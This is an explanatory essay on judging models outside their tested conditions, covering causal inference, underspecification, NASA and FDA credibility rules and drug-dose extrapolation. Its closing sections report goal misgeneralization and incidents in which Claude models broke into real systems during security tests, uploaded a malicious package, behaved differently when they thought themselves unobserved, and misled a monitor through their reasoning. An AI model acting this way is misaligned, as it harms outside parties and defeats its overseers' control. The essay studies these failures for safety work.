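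The warm-ocean runs are also an intervention, because they change only the sea temperature. In the historical data, sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together. Henn and colleagues kept carbon dioxide out of the inputs because a model can use its steady rise to memorise when particular events happened. But a model can still learn to treat a warmer sea as a sign of more greenhouse gas. A model that relies on this link could give the wrong answer in the warm-ocean runs even if it matched the past perfectly.

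Some of the divergence may be an artifact of the input data rather than a failure of the models. Several models need a sea temperature at every point on the map, including land, so their developers filled the land with fixed values. For ArchesWeather, cBottle and one other model, these values stayed the same when the ocean warmed. These networks therefore received an unfamiliar temperature jump at every coast, which is unrelated to how a real atmosphere would respond.

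Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, cite Falasca (2025) in raising the concern that an emulator can forecast well and reproduce the statistics of an unchanging climate, yet still respond in a physically wrong way when something pushes the climate away from its usual state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that simple learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce such forced responses.

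An experiment by Lancelin and colleagues shows how an emulator can fail on rare events even without climate change. They treated PlaSim, a simplified physics model that needs little enough computing power to run 50,000 times, as the truth. They trained an emulator on 100 simulated years and used it to estimate how often heatwaves of a given strength would occur. The estimates were wrong even for events expected about once a decade. For France, the estimate was right for a heatwave expected about once in 2,000 years, but only because the emulator's curve happened to cross the true one there, so a test at that point alone would have wrongly passed the emulator.

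The emulator was still good at predicting which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. The researchers used it to choose which PlaSim runs to copy and which to stop, while the physics model simulated the heatwaves themselves. With 400 parallel runs, this method gave accurate estimates for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, the rarest they could check.

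## When extrapolation is evidence of a causal mechanism

Suppose a boiler has two gauges, both driven by its pressure Z. The first reads X = Z and the second reads Y = 2Z. A model trained on pairs of readings will find the rule Y = 2X. If the training data stop at X = 10, the rule is still exact at X = 1,000. But if someone moves the first needle to 50 by hand, the second needle stays where it was. The model predicts correctly at 100 times the largest training value without having learned what moves the second needle.

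A model that predicts one pressure gauge's reading from another's can extrapolate successfully without recovering a causal mechanism. Testing it at even higher pressures would not reveal this, because raising the pressure moves both needles together and preserves the relation between them. Moving one needle by hand breaks that relation, even if the new reading is well inside the training range. Whether successful extrapolation is evidence about causes therefore depends on what changed to produce the new inputs.

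### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* gives each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes, usually with a noise term for everything left out. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The table compares the boiler with a rival model in which the first gauge's reading causes the second's.

| | Equations | Second gauge after someone sets X to 50 |
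|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X = Z, Y = 2Z | Still 2Z |
| First gauge drives second | X = Z, Y = 2X | 100 |

The two systems produce identical readings as long as nobody touches the needles. In standard notation, P(Y | X = 50) is the distribution of Y in cases where X happens to be 50, and P(Y | do(X = 50)) is the distribution of Y when someone sets X to 50. The limit in Proposition 1 loosens with more samples, but no number of undisturbed readings would distinguish these two systems.

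### Relations that survive a change of conditions

Researchers often can't intervene, but they may have data from several hospitals, years or experiments. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) showed how to use the differences between such datasets. The relation between an outcome and the set of all its direct causes should stay the same when conditions change elsewhere. Their method tests every possible set of predictors for this stability and keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

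Suppose researchers want to predict the level of a drug in patients' blood, Y, from the dose, X₁, and a urine test, X₂. In suitable units, measured from the averages, the true equations are

Y = X₁ + ε and X₂ = Y + η,

where ε and η are independent noise terms with a variance of 1. The dose has a variance of 1 in clinic A and 4 in clinic B.

| Predictors | Best prediction of Y in clinic A | Best prediction of Y in clinic B | Same relation? |
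|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (error variance 2) | 0 (error variance 5) | No |
| Urine test | 0.67X₂ (0.67) | 0.83X₂ (0.83) | No |
| Dose | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) | Yes |
| Both | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | Yes |

Two sets of predictors pass, and only the dose is in both, so the method identifies the dose as a cause. Ordinary model selection would choose the formula with both predictors, because it has the lowest error in each clinic. Suppose clinic C uses a cruder urine test, with a noise variance of 9. The error variance of the two-predictor formula rises to 2.5, while that of the formula using only the dose stays at 1.

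If each statistical test wrongly rejects a true relation at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% every variable the method selects is a direct cause. This is because the set of true causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, any variable shared by all the passing sets must belong to it. The method may still miss causes, and it selects no variables when the data come from a single environment.

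The guarantee requires that the changes between environments do not act directly on the outcome and that no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its predictors. For example, given boiler readings at several pressures but no record of the pressure, the method would wrongly identify the first gauge as a cause of the second. The main version of the guarantee also assumes linear relations and the same noise in the outcome in every environment.

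Peters and colleagues compared their method with six alternatives in 100 simulated settings. Their method kept the rate of false causal claims to about 5% or less, while every alternative reached 40% or more in some settings. Because of this caution, however, it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

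An extrapolation test adds one more environment, so a relation that still holds there has been tested only against that kind of change. Aguilar and colleagues note that several training environments can provide information that a single training range lacks. Peters and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, disturbing each predictor separately is enough to identify all the direct causes.

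### What robust performance would prove

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. An agent in the theorem is anything that chooses outputs to maximise a score, so it also covers classifiers and forecasting models.

The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a machine will run or jam, and wins a point for a correct bet. Experimenters want to know p, the probability that the machine runs when a certain valve is open.

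1. They tell the agent that they will open the valve with probability q, and otherwise jam the machine by hand.
2. The machine now runs with probability qp, so the best bet changes from "jam" to "run" when qp passes one half.
3. They vary q until the agent changes its bet. If this happens at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
4. They repeat the procedure with the valve closed. If the agent now changes its bet at a different q, the valve affects the machine.

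If p is below one half, the experimenters can force the machine to run instead of jamming it. Richens and Everitt extend this procedure backwards from the score through each variable's causes, and recover the whole causal structure and its probabilities. If the agent's expected score can fall slightly short of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost.

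The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent does nearly as well as possible under every *local intervention*, a change that sets or transforms a variable without reference to the others. It must also do so under every random mixture of these interventions, including those on variables it can't observe.
- The agent's choice affects its score but not the environment, as with most forecasts.
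- The best choice depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- Causal effects do not cancel out exactly, which can happen only in rare, finely tuned cases.

No finite test meets the first assumption. Even with ten on-off variables, there are 59,048 ways to fix one or more of them, and infinitely many mixtures of those changes. A benchmark samples a few changes and usually reports average performance. The theorem requires a limit on the shortfall under every change. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but the theorem does not determine how much.

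Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* for agents that pursue goals over many steps. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has several meanings. In the theorem, it means the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The theorem assumes that these probabilities are fixed and that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another. It also assumes that, for every goal with up to n parts, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

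The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. It will try an action 100 times, and it can aim either for at most r successes or for more than r. A good agent switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches the median number of successes, and its first move reveals its choice. If it switches at about r = 30, the action works about 30% of the time. In general, the error in an estimate of a probability P is at most

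√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and to less general agents.

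An agent can have a world model in this sense without knowing every causal relation in its environment. An agent that controls only the boiler's pressure can learn how each adjustment moves both needles without learning whether one needle moves the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their theorem concerns only the information in the agent's choices, so it does not prove that the agent uses a world model to plan.

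### Equal scores and different behaviour

Researchers usually have a few trained models and a few tests, far fewer than the theorems require. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting difficulty in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training method is *underspecified* if it can return many models that score equally well on new data from the training range but behave differently elsewhere.

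Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 10% a day. In a city of a million people, the first pair predicts a peak of about 63,000 people infected at once, and the second about 300,000.

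Both versions contain the right mechanism, so a bad forecast from one of them would wrongly count as evidence against it. Medical studies of how long patients stay infectious could determine D and so settle which version to use.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict which classifiers would do best on the pixelated ones. The researchers also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, all about equally accurate for British patients. The models' ranking on those patients had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on patients from other backgrounds.

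Underspecification differs from the problem of training data in which a misleading cue helps predict the answer. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that fits such data as well as possible will use the ink, so retraining on the same data won't help. Repeating the training with different random seeds helps distinguish the two problems. If all the models fail in the same way, the data or the design is the likely cause. If some pass and others fail, the training data and method did not determine the behaviour, and one model's pass is weak evidence that another will pass.

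*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Brunet et al., 2023) showed that explanations of equally accurate models can also differ on which inputs mattered. Disagreement between the models' predictions did not reliably indicate disagreement between their explanations. Models that extrapolate identically may therefore still rely on different inputs.

### Changing the inputs and the internal activity

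Changing a single feature of a model's input can show what the model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues did this with 100 language models trained to score how similar two sentences are. Each model compared "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The difference between the two scores measures how strongly a model associates a job with one sex. The correlation between these differences and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their ordinary test scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90.

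Editing an input shows how the model responds, but judging the response requires knowing what the real system would do. If someone sets X to 50 in the boiler model's input, the model predicts Y = 100. Only someone who has held the real gauge's needle at 50, or who knows how the gauges work, can tell that this prediction is wrong for an intervention.

Researchers can also change a network's internal activity, as in the experiments on the cube-puzzle networks. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When the experimenters altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training.

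Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because requiring an agent to respond sensibly to interventions on its internal model amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model. The objection is strongest when researchers assume a sensible response in order to extract the model, and it seems weaker when they measure the response and could have found none.

A further check is whether a network's internal parts keep the same role outside the training range. Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*. Physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, receive a penalty during training for breaking a known equation. The main test used Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow,

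∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the velocity and ν is the viscosity. Training covered times from 0 to 1. The researchers slightly scaled up the weights of one layer at a time and recorded which layer had the largest effect on each of seven physical quantities. They repeated this 100 times, matched each quantity to the layer that came first most often, and then did the same for other time windows.

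| Time window | Prediction error | Quantities matched to the same layer as before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3.9% | (starting point) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5.4% | 2 of 7 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.9% | 2 of 7 |
| 1 to 2 | 31.8% | 1 of 7 |

Most of the matches had already changed between 0.5 and 0.8, inside the training range, so extrapolation can't be the only cause. The original matches were also weak. For six of the seven quantities, the leading layer came first in at most 35 of the 100 repetitions, so a small change in sensitivity could put a different layer first. Viscosity had the clearest match, at 69 of 100, but scaling up that layer usually moved the output opposite to the direction physics predicts. A layer can therefore have a large effect on a quantity without playing the physical role the match suggests.

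The study covers only two simple systems, with one trained network for each, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about PINNs in general. The second system, a damped spring, also shows that penalizing a network for breaking an equation need not make it obey that equation beyond the training range. The network's error was 1.1% up to time 1. After that, its prediction stopped oscillating and settled at the wrong position, while the true motion died away around zero.

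### Designing a test that can support a causal claim

A pass is stronger evidence for the mechanism when a model without it was less likely to pass. Suppose a model with the mechanism would pass 95% of the time and a model that learned a rival pattern would pass 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by 19, so odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4. If the rival would also pass 95% of the time, as the boiler rule would in any test that changes only the pressure, the odds stay at 1 to 4.

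Researchers can keep a wrong method's chance of passing low by fixing the prediction, the pass mark and the choice of model before they see the test data. If a wrong method has a 5% chance of passing with any one random seed, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent runs.

The plausible rivals should also predict different results on the test. In the drug example, this means changing the quality of the urine test, because widening the range of doses does not change the accuracy of either remaining formula. Extrapolating in several independent directions rules out more rivals than extrapolating further in one. Each new test multiplies the odds again only if passing the earlier tests does not make the rival more likely to pass the new one. Tests at 20 and 40 times the training range along the same axis rarely meet this condition.

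Interventions give the most direct evidence, provided that researchers compare the results with chance. Peters and colleagues tested causal claims about yeast using measurements of 6,170 genes from ordinary yeast and from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When their method identified one gene as a cause of another, they checked the claim against the strain that lacked the first gene. They had left that strain out of the data used to find the link. They counted the claim as correct if the second gene's activity fell in the highest or lowest 1% of its usual range. About 9.2% of random guesses would meet this standard, so a method needs a much higher success rate to show that it identifies causes.

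A model that has learned the mechanism can also fail an intervention test if the input is unlike any in training. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping each variable within its training range and breaking only the usual link between variables, as with the smaller cut in the star's mass. In the boiler example, moving the first needle by hand from 5 to 6 would reveal more about causes than raising the pressure a thousandfold.

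## Deciding whether to rely on a model in conditions it has never met

Engineers and regulators sometimes have to decide whether to rely on a model's prediction when the decisive test is impossible, too dangerous or still to come. A boiler model is easy to test by moving a gauge needle by hand, but nobody can melt the core of a working power station to test a model of reactor accidents, or observe how people react to a new drug before the first person takes it.

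### The validated range and the range of use

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage to the wing's heat-resistant tiles with a model called Crater, although it was based on experiments with pieces hundreds of times smaller. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater usually exaggerated the damage from small pieces. The foam had broken a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

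NASA wrote its rules for models partly in response to the accident investigation. The current version, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), distinguishes two regions. The *domain of validation* contains all the inputs for which a model's results agree acceptably with measurements or another accepted reference. The *domain of operation* contains the conditions in which the real system works or will work. Either can differ from the training range. For example, training data may cover conditions in which nobody has compared the finished model with independent measurements.

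A model can have a different domain of validation for each of its outputs. A learned weather model, for example, may predict a cyclone's position reliably but not its peak winds. A region that encloses every successful comparison can also contain wide gaps, like the missing speeds that caused errors in the video models.

NASA allows analysts to use a model outside its domain of validation, but they must attach a warning to the results. The warning must state what type of limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect on the results.

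### More evidence for higher stakes

NASA decides how strictly a project should follow the standard by rating the consequence of a wrong decision and the model's influence on that decision. Consequences range from negligible to catastrophic, which includes death and permanent disability. Influence is how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence. In the table, "full" means the project should meet every requirement, "optional" means managers and NASA's technical authority decide whether it should, and "low" means there is no pressing need to do so.

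| Model's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Low | Optional | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Low | Optional | Optional | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Low | Optional | Optional | Optional | Full |
| Minor | Low | Low | Low | Optional | Optional |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low | Low | Optional |

A model's influence is controlling if it is the only source of evidence. If there are no data from the real system in its real environment, the influence is at least moderate. A moderate rating also requires ample tests of similar systems in similar environments and credible results from another model. A prediction about unprecedented conditions in which people could die therefore always falls under "full".

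NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. A model reaches level 2 if its key results match data from a similar system, and level 3 if they match data from the real system in a representative environment. Level 4 requires agreement across the real system's full range of operation in its actual environment, which can't be shown for conditions that have never occurred. But NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports any shortfall, so managers can still approve a poorly validated model as long as they know what they are accepting.

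The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar approach for AI models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its non-binding draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), ties a model's credibility to its *context of use*, meaning its specific role in answering a specific question. Developers define the question and the context, assess the risk, and plan how to establish credibility. They then carry out the plan, document any departures from it along with the results, and decide whether the model is adequate.

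As in NASA's scheme, the risk combines the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision, according to Crowell & Moring's law firm summary, *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025). Suppose a drug occasionally causes a dangerous reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the model alone decides, both its influence and the consequence of an error are high. If nurses watch every participant overnight whatever the model predicts, the same model has little influence and needs much less evidence. Developers who can't collect more evidence can therefore lower the risk by giving the model a smaller role.

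The FDA took these ideas from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. A learned model usually has no physical equations to support its predictions beyond the tested conditions, so a framework built for physics-based models may not require enough evidence for one. The draft adds questions about whether the training data are relevant and reliable, though. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also take a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*).

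### From a rat to the first human dose

Regulators have a well-established method for choosing the first human dose of a drug. FDA guidance from 2005 starts from the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in animals. It then assumes that safe doses are proportional to body surface area. Surface area grows more slowly than weight, so larger animals have a lower safe dose per kilogram. The conversion is

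human dose = animal dose × k(animal) / k(human),

where both doses are in milligrams per kilogram and k is the ratio of weight to surface area. Its standard value is 6 for a rat, 12 for a monkey and 37 for an adult human.

If rats tolerate 50 mg/kg, the equivalent human dose is 50 × 6/37, or 8.1 mg/kg. The developer repeats the calculation for each species tested, normally takes the lowest result, and divides it by a safety factor, usually 10, to get the starting dose. If the rat result is the lowest, the starting dose is 0.81 mg/kg, or about 49 mg for a 60 kg person.

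A 60 kg person is 400 times heavier than a 150-gram rat. The surface-area rule is used to extrapolate the dose across this difference, and the safety factor allows for errors in the rule. Suppose safe total doses grow in proportion to weight to the power b. The safe human dose would then be 50 × 400^(b − 1) mg/kg, which stays above the starting dose as long as b is greater than about 0.31. The surface-area rule assumes b is about 0.67, so the starting dose would still be safe if the true exponent were only half that.

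A safety factor gives much less protection if the drug works differently in people. In 2006 a London clinic gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, which converts to about 16 mg/kg in humans. The volunteers received 0.1 mg/kg, a safety factor of about 160, yet all six became critically ill within hours, though they survived. Later research found that a type of immune cell involved in the reaction carries the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys, so the monkeys could tolerate very high doses without having the same reaction.

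The clinic had also started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so it had treated all the volunteers before the first serious symptoms gave it a reason to stop. European regulators later advised developers of high-risk drugs to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers.

### Safeguards and their limits

Operators can set an alarm for inputs outside the training range, but checking each variable separately isn't enough. Suppose temperature and pressure in a chemical plant have a correlation of 0.95. If both are two standard deviations above average, the reading is fairly ordinary. If temperature is two above and pressure two below, each value is still within its usual range, but the combination is extremely unusual. The *Mahalanobis distance* accounts for the correlation ρ:

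√((x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)),

where x and y are the two readings in standard deviations from their averages. The distance is 2.0 for the first reading and 12.6 for the second.

Such an alarm can detect changes only in the variables it receives. If the plant switches to a different coolant and no sensor records this, the readings may look normal while the model's predictions become wrong. The alarm also measures how unfamiliar the inputs are rather than how wrong the predictions are, so it would have gone off for every wide exoplanet orbit, including those that the regression on logarithms predicted well.

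Uncertainty estimates can fail in the same conditions as the predictions. Several tanh networks may agree outside the training range because they all level off there. A *Gaussian process* is a common method that gives an error band with each prediction. In its usual form, it widens the band as inputs move away from the data, but only up to a width set by the model's assumptions. If the true curve keeps rising, it eventually leaves the band and stays outside it. Comparing several candidate equations helps only if they don't all leave out the same term.

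Physical constraints rule out some impossible predictions, such as a machine that creates energy, but many wrong predictions satisfy them. The network that predicted a planet would stay in its old circular orbit after its star lost half its mass would pass a check on angular momentum, because a planet moving at constant speed in a circle conserves it.

An engineer can also check a complicated model against a simple one, for instance by comparing a neural network's temperature forecast with a basic heat-balance calculation and shutting the plant down if they differ too much. This works if the simple model stays reliable where the network doesn't. If both models depend on the same mistaken assumption, they may agree and both be wrong.

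*Staged extension* collects new data in small steps beyond the range already tested. Test pilots approach a new aircraft's top speed this way, comparing each flight with the prediction before they go faster. Each step shortens the remaining extrapolation. The pilots need to set the stopping rule in advance because they may be tempted to explain away a bad result and continue. The method also depends on trouble appearing gradually, and it gives little protection against a sudden threshold, a delayed effect or an irreversible accident.

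Testing can also miss rare failures. If a system causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 uses will cause none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, operators would need about 30,000 uses without a single failure, all in conditions like those the system will face later.

### From test behaviour to the open internet

When an AI system takes actions, developers have to predict how it will behave in new conditions, as well as how accurate it will be. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an early failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. During training, an agent trying to get the coin would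 have behaved the same way as one trying to go right. The researchers called this failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

The CoinRun agent was a small network that could only play one game, but in 2026 the same problem of extrapolating from tests arose with systems that could break into computers. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which they broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software.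 Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.

When Anthropic published its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, in July 2026, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. If so, stronger signs that the surroundings were real should have stopped them. The researchers later tested this by editing the incident records and rerunning the models from chosen points.

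For Mythos 5, the prediction mostly failed. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificates, just before it committed to the upload made it more likely to say that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without these details. Only an explicit statement that a server was on the live internet stopped it from using the original upload route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

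Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In its written reasoning, the model described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model acted against the company in the reruns.

| Added to the record | Reruns with action against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
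| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 therefore responded to signs about permission but not to signs about reality. Only the edited records could show that the two models had done similar things for different reasons. A single good outcome was also misleading, because a third model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but did so in only about 5.5% of reruns from that point.

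Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to different copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. The company did not find a single cause, but it suggests models may tend to assume a simulation when uncertain because many of their training environments are simulated. That assumption would be correct throughout the training range but wrong on the open internet.

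The company's tests before release had not revealed the problem. They had covered cybersecurity in general, but none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real, so this combination lay outside the domain of validation.

### Why AI behaviour is harder to extrapolate than physics

Unlike a steel beam, an AI system can pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently. A test measures how often the system causes harm in situations that look like tests, but a developer needs to know how often it would cause harm in situations that look real. If every test looks like a test, running more of them only makes the estimate of the first rate more precise. The orbit networks had the same kind of gap in their data because they trained with a single value for the star's mass.

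Tests can make a system look too safe if it behaves well only when it appears to be under observation, or too dangerous if it causes harm only when the harm seems imaginary. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the surroundings, or the people in them, as fake in its reasoning. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary use, so the percentages are poor estimates of the risk in deployment, though they are useful for comparing the models.

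The apparent audience also seemed to matter. When promised that operators would not read its reply, Mythos 5 admitted in 27% of its answers that it might be causing harm, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small.

The surface-area rule relates a safe dose in a rat to a safe dose in a person. AI developers also have no established rule that relates an agent's behaviour in a short test to its behaviour over the 10 to 34 hours these runs lasted. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came just before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between, a drop that a short test could miss. It is also unclear what a tenfold safety margin would mean for a goal.

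A monitor can share the mistaken assumption of the model it checks, just as a rival model can. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The company's newer monitors, which are designed to block escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behaviour, and the cybersecurity filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But these safeguards were checked against known incidents, so the results provide less evidence about new kinds of failure.

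### Whether understanding should come first

Some people would not rely on a system in dangerous new conditions until researchers understand how it works. They can argue that even a long record of success covers only the conditions in which it was collected. A million more CoinRun levels with the coin on the right would not have revealed what the agent was pursuing. Understanding the mechanism might have, and it could also show which changes in conditions would make the agent fail.

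Others would accept a strong predictive record combined with monitoring. People took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Nobody fully understands the learned models that weather services use, but the services rely on them because new observations test them every day. A demand for understanding can also create false confidence. Planck believed he had derived Wien's formula from basic principles shortly before it failed. And the tools for understanding large networks are still immature. Anthropic's researchers trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than their own measurements of the models' internal activity, even though relying on that reasoning had misled them in July.

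A record of accurate predictions seems sufficient where errors appear quickly and people can correct them, as in daily weather forecasting. It is much weaker support for an irreversible decision. Aspirin's record also came from people taking ordinary doses, so it involved little extrapolation. But requiring a complete explanation would rule out almost every drug and every large AI model.

A more practical approach is to identify the assumption the extrapolation depends on and test it directly. For TGN1412, the critical assumption was that monkey and human immune cells would respond alike, and scientists later reproduced the dangerous reaction in human cells in the laboratory. For an AI agent about to receive new powers, the assumption might be that it will stop when it lacks permission. Developers can test this by changing the signs of permission while keeping the task the same, over runs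 as long as those in real use. Until then, they can limit the consequences of a failure by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.
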